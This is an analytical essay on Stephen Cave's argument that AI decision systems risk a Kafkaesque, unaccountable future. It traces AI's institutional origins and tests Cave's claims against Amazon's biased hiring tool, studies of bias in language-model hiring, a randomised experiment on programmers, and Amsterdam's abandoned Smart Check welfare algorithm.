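# Stephen Cave's argument that AI must be democratised to avoid a Kafkaesque future

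## What Cave argued in 2018 and 2019

On 4 January 2019 the Guardian published "To save us from a Kafkaesque future, we must democratise AI", an opinion article by Stephen Cave, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge. It was about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them or whether a court expects them to reoffend. Cave argued that such systems tend to be opaque and unaccountable because governments, armies and large companies paid for the technology, and it automates their way of thinking. He argued that without intervention it would carry past injustices into the future. He therefore wanted people whom those institutions had excluded, colonised or victimised to help develop and deploy it.

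The article reworked a speech Cave had given a month earlier, on 4 December 2018. The full text of the speech, *The ethical and political questions raised by AI* (Cave, 2019), came out on 28 January 2019 and contains most of the detail of the argument.

Cave was then executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge had launched with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley in October 2016 on a ten-year grant of £10 million. He had taken a doctorate in philosophy and then, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's profile *Stephen Cave*, spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat. He does not draw on this experience of a large bureaucracy in the speech.

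### The occasion

Cave first made the argument to people connected with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a new British research body. The institute began as a proposal for an independent convention on data ethics and AI, which the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, had developed with several partners. *Social well-being and data ethics* (Gardam, 2017) set out that proposal in December 2017. The foundation announced the institute on 27 March 2018 (techUK, 2018) and committed £5 million over five years. In September it appointed Sir Alan Wilson, the outgoing head of the Alan Turing Institute, as executive chair to lead an 18-month development phase (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2018). Cave spoke three months into that phase, when the institute's priorities could still be influenced. The foundation also commissioned a project from his own centre, the Leverhulme Centre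 for the Future of Intelligence, to inform the institute's strategy.

According to its prospectus, the institute's purpose was to "ensure data and AI work for people and society". Its three aims were to build evidence about how data and AI affect people, to convene "diverse voices" to reach a shared understanding of the ethical issues, and to define good practice. The web edition of the prospectus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Context, agenda and ways of working* (2018), has the same date as Cave's speech and lists many of the problems he raised. It states that decisions based on machine learning are typically not transparent, and that training data (the past records from which a machine-learning system derives its rules) can make them biased.

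Cave acknowledged the overlap but explained the problems differently. The prospectus gives transparency as an example of an issue that may have a technical solution. Cave argued that the lack of transparency came from the institutions that commissioned and used the technology, so a technical fix would not address the cause.

### Kafka's court

Franz Kafka wrote *The Trial* in 1914 and 1915, and it appeared in 1925, after his death. In David Wyllie's translation (2005), Josef K., the chief clerk of a bank, wakes on his thirtieth birthday to find strangers in his lodgings who tell him that he is under arrest. When he asks why, one of them replies that they are not allowed to tell him. Their supervisor does not know whether K. faces a charge. K. remains free to go to work while his case proceeds out of sight. The accused and his lawyer may not see the court's records or the indictment, so they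 draft their submissions without knowing what they have to answer. On the eve of K.'s thirty-first birthday, two men walk him to a quarry and stab him, though he has never seen his judge.

Cave takes opacity and a lack of accountability from the story as the two features of a "Kafkaesque" institution. The people affected by a decision cannot find out how the decision-maker reached it or on what data, and no identifiable person or body has to justify it or correct it if it was wrong. The arresting officers in the novel describe themselves as junior men with a job to do, and Cave expects the people who will install AI in councils, hospitals and police services to be similar. He imagines well-meaning staff trying to save time and money, unaware that they might be undermining somebody's rights.

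Cave does not separate the different sources of opacity. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at scale. Kafka's court mostly practises secrecy, since somebody holds the file and refuses to show it. It also has a rough counterpart to the third source. Junior officials see only their own portion of a case and do not learn the verdict or the reasons for it, so even an honest one could not explain the outcome to K. An institution can end secrecy by opening its files, but that does much less for a person whose case went through a model that its own builders cannot follow.

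The novel fits the argument poorly in two respects. Cave begins by asking his listeners to picture a system that is "discriminatory by its nature" and sorts people into winners and losers. Yet K. is a senior bank employee, and nothing suggests that the court pursues him because he belongs to a disadvantaged group. The novel illustrates opacity and evasion of responsibility well enough, but Cave's later points about historical injustice need other support. Kafka's court is also not very machine-like. K.'s lawyer explains that personal connections with officials matter most in a defence, and some of the staff take bribes. The court is frightening partly because of this favouritism, which an automated system might conceivably reduce. Cave could fairly reply that he himself calls the book "hyperbolic" and "parodic", and that he uses it as a picture of bureaucracy, not as evidence about it.

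### The argument in steps

Cave presented his argument to an audience and then in a newspaper, without numbering his premises. In order, they are roughly as follows.

1. AI systems that make important decisions about people resemble Kafka's court: they are opaque, and nobody answers for what they decide. (A description of the present.)
2. The resemblance has a cause. States, armies and large firms funded the technology for their own purposes, and its developers copied the way those bodies make decisions. (History.)
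3. Unless somebody intervenes, such systems will carry old injustices into new decisions. (Prediction.)
4. The people whom those institutions failed are well placed to see the faults. (A claim about who knows what, and by implication a prediction that their presence would help.)
5. Those people must therefore take part in developing and deploying AI. (A moral claim.)

The second step distinguishes Cave's argument from the more familiar complaint that algorithms are biased and hard to understand. Cave claims that governments and corporations "largely funded" the developers of digital technology, and that the models of reasoning in these systems "were taken directly from these bureaucracies". The second claim is stronger and needs separate evidence, because a ministry can fund research without supplying the researchers' idea of how to think. In the speech, Cave supports both claims by referring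 to a conference on the history of AI that the historian Jonnie Penn had organised at Cave's centre. He then draws the bold conclusion that the intelligence in "artificial intelligence" is that of an organisation which processes data about people's lives and puts them into categories, and has little to do with the intelligence of a composer, a care worker or a doctor.

Cave was already moving in this direction in 2017, when he told Harry Armstrong in the interview *AI* (2017) that people picture AI too much as a humanoid robot, and that technology comes out of a particular legal, political and cultural framework which shapes it. In the speech, he gives the second idea a name, saying that the object of concern is a socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, institutions and power relations through which it works. If that is the right unit to examine, inspecting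 the software alone will miss much of what makes a decision unjust.

Cave offers several mechanisms for the third step. The data may be distorted because the police have examined some groups too closely, because drug trials have studied women too little, or because the records contain the prejudices of their time. He observes that moral views about the role of women have changed, while the datasets might not have. The developers may come disproportionately from one demographic group. And the buyers are often entrenched institutions, which can use the technology to extend their reach. Only the last of these mechanisms has much to do with the second step, and even that one depends on who uses AI now, not on who paid for it in the 1950s. A system uninfluenced by bureaucratic thinking would still learn from skewed police records. So the prediction could be right even if the history is wrong,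 although Cave presents the two as parts of one story. His wording in the speech is also more careful than the bare prediction suggests. He says these technologies "risk" perpetuating injustice and "threaten" to bind people to it.

Cave barely argues for the fourth step, which is about who can spot a fault. His stated reason for wanting diverse voices is that the non-diverse ones represent "juggernauts of entrenched power", which is about whose interests prevail. The difference affects how much say people from harmed groups should have. If they matter because of what they know, a developer could consult them and keep control of the decision. If they matter because the powerful will otherwise serve themselves, they need a share in the decision.

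The last step depends on Cave's moral premise that progress means making the future better than the past. He reminds his hosts that the Nuffield Foundation dates from 1943, when people still defended colonialism, eugenics was practised against the poor and disabled, and Britain treated homosexuality as a crime. Few in the room would have disputed the premise, but it is much less obvious that it leads to his remedy, since someone could share all of Cave's moral aims and prefer to pursue them through courts or regulators.

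### How the two texts differ

The Guardian article keeps the comparison with Kafka and the claim about origins, and adds more names and examples. Cave uses Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two pioneers of computing, to link the technology to the state. He also mentions an Amazon recruitment tool that disadvantaged women, and cites figures on how few women and members of minorities work in the field. These details make the case more concrete than in the speech, where the examples of bias take up only a sentence or two.

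In the speech, Cave is more generous to the institutions he criticises and discusses socio-technical systems more. He says he does not think councils, judiciaries, police forces, militaries or corporations are "inherently bad", and that all of them can do enormous good. He also gives the new institute the delicate job of being a trusted "but independent and critical partner" of the bodies that will deploy AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society* (2018) lists the institute's founding partners: learned societies, research bodies and funders, along with techUK, which represents technology companies. Cave praises their expertise, but none of them is an organisation of the poor, the disabled or the other groups whose absence worries him.

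Cave was asking his hosts to adopt a more demanding version of one of their own aims. When Wilson became chair, he promised a board that would reflect the "diverse voices" of the institute's mission, and said he was looking for people from different sectors and disciplines. Cave wants diversity to mean including people whom systems of power have excluded, such as women; colonised, in the developing world and elsewhere; or victimised, such as the poor or the disabled. The prospectus asks how society should protect vulnerable and marginalised groups, but Cave wants members of those groups to help make the decisions.

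In the speech, Cave also says that AI can bring better medical care to more people and fit services to individual needs, and that it "surely will transform many lives for the better". He went further in his earlier interview with Armstrong, saying that a public backlash that kept people from reaping the benefits was as big a risk as the technology itself. He hoped that shared driverless cars might remove most cars from the roads and help to undo some of the damage of the last industrial revolution. In the same interview, he said that the conversation about AI should not belong to any one group, including Silicon Valley billionaires. His call for wider participation therefore predates his argument from Kafka and does not depend on it.

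The word "democratise" appears in the article's headline but not in its body or in the speech. Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, so the word may not be Cave's. In the text, he asks for a wider range of people to take part. He does not propose that citizens vote on the use of AI, that parliaments pass new laws, or that a person in Josef K.'s position should have a right to reasons. He comes closest to demanding power for the excluded in the speech, where he wants them to be "fully involved in decisions" about the development, deployment and impact of AI, but he does not say what full involvement would require. This is a little surprising, because a few lines later he says that progressive organisations pushed back against the Kafkaesque institutions of the twentieth century by demanding rights, accountability and transparency.

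## Whether AI inherits the thinking of bureaucracies

Cave argues that AI resembles Kafka's court because the people who built AI copied the way states and companies make decisions. He takes this history from Jonnie Penn, then a doctoral student at Cambridge. Penn's *AI thinks like a corporation—and that’s worrying* appeared in The Economist in November 2018, a few weeks before Cave gave the speech he later reworked for the Guardian. Penn argues that public administration and management heavily influenced AI, and that this influence has been neglected.

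### From the civil service to the Logic Theorist

Penn begins with the historian Jon Agar, whose book *The Government Machine* (2003) follows the British civil service as it grew from 16,000 employees in 1797 to 460,000 in 1999. Agar noticed that a civil service and a digital computer both process large amounts of information by applying a hierarchy of rules that people set in advance but can change. The civil service came first, and in the 1820s the British government subsidised Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, expecting it to be useful to the state. Penn takes this as a sign that people modelled computing machines on their offices. Agar admitted that he could not tell whether the resemblance was trivial or profound. It may well be trivial, since almost anything that handles information on a large scale needs rules and some order of precedence among them.

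The work of Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who studied both organisations and computers, makes the case much stronger. His book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) describes an organisation as a system of decisions. Simon thought people have too little time and knowledge to find the best course of action, so they settle for one that is good enough, which he called "satisficing". In the 1950s he consulted for the RAND Corporation, a think tank supported by the US Air Force. There he worked with the mathematician Allen Newell and the former actuary J. Clifford Shaw to create the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. They presented it in 1956 at the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave AI its name.

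In *Animo nullius*, a later academic paper, Penn (2023) identifies two things that Simon carried over from organisations to the Logic Theorist. One was the decision premise, a fact, rule or aim that an organisation supplies so that its members need not work everything out afresh. A benefits officer, for example, applies the income limit set by the office rather than working out what a just society would owe each applicant. The other was means–ends analysis, which breaks a goal into smaller goals, each a means to the one above it. The program needed such help because there are far too many possible proofs to try them all. It worked backwards, looking for a statement from which the theorem would follow and then trying to prove that statement. It used rules of thumb to decide which attempts were worth making.

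So there was a debt, and it is better documented than most claims about where ideas come from. But Penn's summary in the essay, that Simon made the computer "think like a corporation", goes too far. Simon transferred a method for coping with limited capacity, a problem he thought individuals had before organisations did. Someone planning a long journey also divides it into stages and ignores most of the possible routes. Penn names formal logic as the Logic Theorist's other main source. The program proved theorems and did not hold files on people or sort them into categories, which is what Cave has in mind when he talks about the intelligence of the bureaucracy.

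Simon himself encouraged the larger claim. In a 1957 lecture on operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and business activity, he said that the real inventor of the digital computer was the economist Adam Smith. He reasoned that Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, had applied Smith's division of labour to the calculation of logarithms, and that Babbage had then turned de Prony's system into machinery. Penn treats the lecture as evidence of how Simon saw his own work. That seems fair, although his audience of management scientists was likely to welcome the idea that the computer came from economics.

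Penn also ends less gloomily than Cave. In the essay's last lines, Penn concedes that modern AI can reflect human qualities as well as the "organisational dogma" of the field's early years.

### What the funders paid for

Cave's claim about money is better supported than his claim about ideas. By Penn's count, the twenty or so core participants at Dartmouth included seven with ties to IBM, three from Bell Laboratories, two from RAND and twelve from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then one of the largest defence contractors outside industry. During the 1950s IBM earned more from work on one air-defence system than from leasing its own machines.

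In the Guardian article, Cave supports the point with ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, and correctly says that its first task was calculations for the hydrogen bomb. The US Army had paid for the machine to compute artillery firing tables, but physicists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory used it first, at the end of 1945, to calculate whether a thermonuclear design would work. This is good evidence that military needs drove early computing, but it has little to do with how bureaucracies think, because the problem was one in physics. Kafka imagined the court in *The Trial* at least two decades before ENIAC, whether the novel is dated by its writing, as Cave does, or by its publication. That fits Cave's view that the institutions came before the technology.

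The funders probably did not supply the theory of thought as well. The records that Penn quotes suggest that they had trouble influencing the research at all. John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth workshop, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and got $7,500. Robert Morison, the official who approved the grant, urged him to invite psychologists so that the group would not speculate too wildly about the brain, but none came.

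Funders can, however, shape a field less directly by deciding which ideas survive. Penn contrasts AI with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, which never had a secure place in universities, so its researchers could not train their own students. AI groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon reportedly had budgets in the millions within a decade of Dartmouth. In the 1970s MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute received over 70 per cent of the AI money from the Pentagon's research agency. On this account, researchers had many ideas about thinking, and those that appealed to ministries did well without anyone having to copy a ministry.

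### A line of descent from the market

Frank Rosenblatt's work poses a problem for both versions of the claim. In the late 1950s Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, developed the perceptron, a device that learned to tell patterns apart. It adjusted the strength of the connections between simple units until its answers were right, without anyone writing rules for it. Today's neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, descend from it much more directly than from the Logic Theorist.

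According to Penn, Rosenblatt built the perceptron on theory borrowed from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that markets coordinate knowledge no central authority could collect, because each buyer and seller responds to local conditions and an overall order emerges from their adjustments. Similarly, no single unit in a perceptron holds the concept the network has learned. If Penn is right, one of the main branches of AI descends from ideas about markets, which Hayek championed as an alternative to central administration. Penn counts this as further evidence that AI comes from capitalism and not from the study of the brain. That may be so, but capitalism is much broader than the bureaucracy Cave's article describes, and the market as Hayek understood it does not seem Kafkaesque.

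Hayek's influence on the perceptron is also open to dispute, because brain science seems to have shaped it more than Penn allows. *Making a Mind vs. Modeling the Brain* (Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, 1988) traces Rosenblatt's approach to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that neurons learn by strengthening the connections between them when they are active together. The Hayek book that Rosenblatt cited, *The Sensory Order* (1952), is a work of psychology, although the idea of order without a central director runs through it too.

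The US armed forces funded both the perceptron, through Office of Naval Research grants to Rosenblatt, and the work at RAND. Since the same kind of patron supported two quite different models of thought, it is hard to infer the model from who funded it. The idea that funders selected what suited them fits the next period better. By 1970, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, perceptron research had shrunk to a few underfunded efforts, while supporters of Simon's approach controlled the money and the graduate programmes. But the approach that lost in 1970 is now dominant. If institutional interests explain its return, the relevant institutions are the technology companies of the 2010s, which had enormous stores of data and computing power and stood to gain from methods that needed both. Penn makes a similar argument about the sellers of cloud computing. That argument is plausible, but it concerns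 recent corporate strategy and does not depend on Simon or the civil service.

*An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens the journal issue containing Penn's paper, offers Cave another way to defend continuity. It concedes that early symbol-manipulating programs, the expert systems that followed (databases of if–then rules taken from human specialists) and present-day machine learning have "very little in common" on the face of it, but argues that a set of managerial, military and industrial purposes connects them. It places AI in a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, and traces many tangled origins instead of seeking a single one. This history is more defensible than Cave's, but it doesn't support his claim that developers took their models of reasoning "directly" from bureaucracies. The category is also so broad that it fits many technologies besides AI.

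### Which kinds of opacity a bureaucratic origin explains

Even if AI did originate in bureaucracies, Cave would still need a reason to think it has kept their character, since a technology can lose the character of the people who first made it. Opacity is the natural place to look for that reason, because it is half of what he means by "Kafkaesque". Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity due to secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of learned models is useful because a bureaucratic origin bears differently on each.

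Secrecy is a familiar habit of bureaucracies. A lender that refuses to disclose its scoring model behaves much like the court that will not let K. see his file. But the lender's motive comes from its present business and would be the same whatever the model's origins. People's lack of technical knowledge has even less to do with AI's history. Most people cannot check the engineering of a bridge either, and they rely on others who can.

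For learned models, the history counts against Cave's argument. The programs that draw most on ideas about administration are the easiest to inspect. Simon's theory assumed that an organisation's work could be broken down into decisions whose grounds could be explained, and the Logic Theorist printed out its steps. A large system of if–then rules may be tedious to follow, but a patient reader can find the rule that produced a given result. The systems that even their builders cannot understand descend from Rosenblatt's work on neural networks.

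In an early example described by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Geoffrey Hinton trained a small neural network on family relationships in 1986 without telling it about the features people use to describe them, such as generation and nationality. After training, a few of its units corresponded roughly to those features, but most had no meaning that a person could state. Dreyfus and Dreyfus add that if such a network has to learn one more association, the best interpretation of some of its units will change. The obscurity came from the learning, since this was a toy problem and no institution was involved. An institution that uses a much larger network of this kind to decide people's cases is responsible for that choice, but the obscurity does not come from its being a bureaucracy.

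"Kafkaesque" also means that nobody answers for a decision, and bureaucracies may explain more of this. Penn quotes the political scientist David Runciman, who regards corporations as artificial machines for making decisions. Nobody went to jail for the BP oil spill of 2010, which killed 11 people. Runciman worries that organisations will use AI as another way to escape liability. Here too the problem is what organisations do with the technology now, and lawmakers could act on it without taking any view about the 1950s.

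### Resemblance without ancestry

Comparing AI with bureaucracy can be illuminating even if AI did not descend from bureaucracy. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group large models with markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy because all of them reduce a mass of human information to a summary that people can act on. A price summarises the conditions of production, an official category summarises a population, and a language model summarises a large body of text. Each summary is "lossy", meaning that it leaves out information that nobody can recover from the summary alone. Before 2008, for instance, central banks watched a handful of economic variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building up.

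This gives Cave a better argument than the one from history. People whom an official category describes badly tend to suffer for it, and statistical models have a similar weakness. Farrell and colleagues point out that large models are most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. The comparison also bears on opacity, where models may resemble markets more than bureaucracies. An official who puts someone in a category can usually name the rule, whereas nobody can list all the reasons for a price. If a learned model is more like a price, asking it for reasons as one would ask an official may disappoint.

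Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are intelligent agents or becoming so. That claim is less convincing now that models carry out long tasks on their own, but the point about summaries does not depend on it. They conclude that societies tamed earlier technologies of this sort by building further institutions around them, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking. Building these institutions took long effort by people inside and outside the fields concerned. Cave's remedy could be part of such an effort, but would hardly be all of it.

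Three decades before Cave, Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked in AI, likened it to bureaucracy in its "rigidity, obtuseness, and inability to adapt to changing circumstances". He made the comparison in *Thinking Machines* (1991), which began as a talk in 1987. He complained that the programs were stupid and said little about who controlled them. He traced the fault to the philosophical hope of turning reasoning into calculation, which he found in Hobbes and Leibniz, rather than to bureaucracy. Since bureaucracies have strengths as well as weaknesses, Winograd concluded that designers should find uses that suited the technology. The comparison fitted the rule-based programs of the time, none of which could hold an everyday conversation. It fits current language models much less well, although plenty of the software that decides on benefits or fines still works by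 fixed rules.

Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, drew on Kafka before Cave did. In 2001 he proposed *The Trial* as a metaphor for computer databases, at a time when writers on privacy more often invoked Orwell's Big Brother. He worried that organisations were indifferent to the people in their databases, compiling dossiers and acting on them carelessly without giving those people a meaningful part in the process. Solove and Hartzog (2024) return to the novel in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy*. Privacy laws have mostly tried to remedy powerlessness by giving individuals control over their data, through notices, consent and rights of access and correction. But Kafka's characters submit to authority even when nobody forces them, and blame themselves for the result. Solove and Hartzog think real people are similar enough that giving them control will fail. They argue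 that the law should restrict what organisations may do with personal data. Woodrow Hartzog, in an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (2024), spoke of "affirmative substantive obligations" on those who collect the information.

A novel is weak evidence about how people behave, and Solove and Hartzog admit that Kafka exaggerates. Their view is better supported by the fact that people do not read privacy notices. Their objection does not apply directly to Cave's proposal, because he asks for members of harmed groups to help build and run AI, and does not expect each person to manage their own data. But it still raises a difficulty for him, because K. takes part in his case energetically and gains nothing, since the court sets all the terms.

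## How past discrimination enters automated decisions, and whether inclusion prevents it

Cave predicts that AI will carry old injustices into new decisions. This requires only a record of past decisions and a program that finds patterns in it. His example in the Guardian article is the recruitment tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters had revealed it three months earlier, citing five anonymous people who knew the project.

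### Amazon's recruitment tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes a tool that an Amazon team began building in 2014. One of Dastin's five sources said they wanted a program that could pick the best five CVs out of a hundred. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men. The models recognised about 50,000 terms, and the tool gave each candidate one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral.

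The models gave little weight to skills that were common among the applicants, such as writing computer code, which makes statistical sense because a term that appears on almost every CV does not help to distinguish candidates. But they marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

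Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other, equally discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence of how a model picks up a bias, but much weaker evidence that the bias kept anyone from getting a job.

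Dastin traces the problem to the large majority of men among the applicants, but that can't be the full explanation. If Amazon had hired female and male applicants at the same rate, a model trained to predict who would be hired would not have learned to mark women down, however few had applied. Either female applicants had been less likely to be hired, or the models favoured people who resembled the existing staff. Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, takes the second view. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* argues that a program that selects CVs like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

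### How a gap becomes an exclusion

Suppose that 900 men and 100 women applied to a company in the past, all equally qualified, and that it hired 180 of the men (20%) and 10 of the women (10%). The company then fits a model to these records to predict an applicant's chance of being hired. Since the applicants' qualifications don't differ, the most accurate prediction is 20% for every man and 10% for every woman.

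So far the model's scores only reflect the old discrimination. But the company wants a shortlist, so it sets a cut-off at 0.15, which every man passes and every woman fails. The new system therefore shortlists no women, although the old recruiters hired one in ten. The cut-off turns a modest difference in score into a difference between yes and no. If the company had drawn lots instead, with each applicant's chance equal to their score, it would have preserved the two-to-one gap.

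Deleting the applicant's sex from the records does not necessarily help. Suppose that 60 of the women, and none of the men, have the word "women's" on their CVs, as in "women's chess club", and that the company had hired women at the same rate whether or not their CVs included it. The model now gives those 60 women a score of 0.10. The other 940 applicants, of whom the company hired 184, get about 0.196. The cut-off therefore excludes women whose CVs include the word and admits women whose CVs do not.

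If the company deletes that word too, a weaker clue can take its place. Suppose "executed" appears on the CVs of 450 men and 10 women, again with no effect on hiring within either sex. Applicants who used the verb score 0.198 and the rest 0.183. Both groups pass the cut-off, but a company that wants only the 460 highest-scoring applicants will shortlist 450 men and 10 women. Women were 10 per cent of the applicants but are about 2 per cent of the shortlist, although nothing in the model refers to sex.

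Of the three faults in data that Cave lists, this example has only the records of old prejudice. More data of the same kind would only let the model estimate the prejudice more precisely. Another fault is too much scrutiny. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will record more of the offences committed there, and a model trained on their records will overestimate how likely its residents are to reoffend. This data is wrong about people's behaviour, not just about how others treated them. The third fault is too little research on a group. A model then has few cases to learn from and will tend to make more mistakes about the group's members, in either direction. Collecting more data would remedy this fault.

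### Language models as recruiters

Amazon's models learned from one company's files. An employer today can instead give CVs to a large language model that has learned from an enormous body of text. Most recent studies find that these models do not favour men, although one would expect them to if past discrimination carries over unless somebody intervenes.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports tests of fourteen models, thirteen of them for differences by sex, using over 24,000 paired postings per model. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. The results for race shifted similarly, from an advantage for white candidates to no gap or an advantage for black candidates of up to about three points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) likewise reports that, in a Japanese setting, candidates with female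 names scored higher than identically qualified men. The difference was fairly small overall, and one of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, showed no statistically significant gap.

An earlier study, *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), found more erratic results. It gave models a job description and made them choose between an equally qualified man and woman. Ministral chose the woman 1.4 per cent of the time and Gemma 87.3 per cent. The most balanced model, Llama-3.1, chose her 41 per cent of the time. A forced choice between equals works much like the cut-off in the invented example, so a slight preference may produce a very lopsided result. That could explain why some of these results are so extreme, but probably not why they point in opposite directions.

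Older patterns of discrimination persist. In the same study, models recommended men more often for construction and women more often for personal care. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for a man.

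So Cave's prediction fails for these models if it means that groups who lost in the past will keep losing in hiring. He could reply that developers have intervened, since after a commercial model has learned from raw text, they usually train it not to discriminate. This could plausibly explain the reversal, but these results don't establish that it does. If it does, the developers corrected the old bias and in some cases replaced it with the opposite one, which is unfair to the men it disadvantages. An employer could also bring back Amazon's problem by training such a model further on its own hiring records.

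### Biased programmers or biased data

Cave wants a wider range of developers, but he does not address whether different programmers, given the same data, would build a fairer system. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in a large randomised experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?*.

The researchers asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's scores in a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task counted as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in the training data, 8.2 million predictions in all. Because everyone in the dataset had taken the test, the researchers could compare each prediction with the person's real score. They also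 had the programs assess pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first got training data with realistic gaps in who was included, and the second got data without those gaps. The third got the data with gaps and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language paper on how to correct for the gaps. Within each group, the researchers also varied the financial or other incentives for good performance.

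Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came about because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on an implicit bias test wrote less biased code. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less variable, but did little to reduce bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice and wrote worse programs than those who had only the reminder.

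This counts against the simplest argument for inclusion, though not decisively. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers were Black or Latino, roughly twenty people, which is too few to learn much about them from the experiment. The researchers had also already chosen the task, the data and the measure of success, so an engineer who thought it was a mistake to rank job applicants this way could not act on that view.

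One finding in favour of mixed teams is that averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, because two male programmers' errors were more likely to be correlated. If two sets of errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only a quarter when the correlation is 0.5. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that both programmers take from the data. In the invented example, a man and a woman who each fitted a model to the company's records would both give female applicants 0.10, so their average would also be 0.10.

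### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Cave also asks for harmed groups to have a part in deploying AI, and a project in Amsterdam tested that idea. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a system to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm had helped cause a scandal in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using interviews and the city's records.

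Amsterdam chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city also tried to avoid details, such as postcodes, that can stand in for ethnicity. But it trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of people whom caseworkers had chosen. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that over half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

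Amsterdam also had to decide what fairness meant. It chose to equalise the share of each group that the system wrongly flagged. In the first version, this was 17.68 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 per cent of Dutch ones, so the system seemed biased against the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.60 per cent of the Dutch and 33.33 per cent of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, closing one of these gaps tends to widen another, and technical skill cannot settle which gap matters more.

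The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants with serious errors, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants without serious errors. In tests, this removed most of the gap in wrongful flags by nationality, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

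In the autumn of 2021, the city had begun consulting the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and people who represent their interests. The council's comments led officials to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

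The pilot took place later in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

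The welfare recipients were right to distrust the system, and officials could have avoided most of the wasted effort by listening to them. That supports Cave's view that people whom institutions have failed are well placed to see faults. But nobody on the council could have predicted that the bias would shift to women and Dutch citizens, and removing variables at the council's request did not prevent this. Only a statistical test on real cases revealed it. The council also had no power to stop the project, so the case tested consultation, which is less than Cave asks for.

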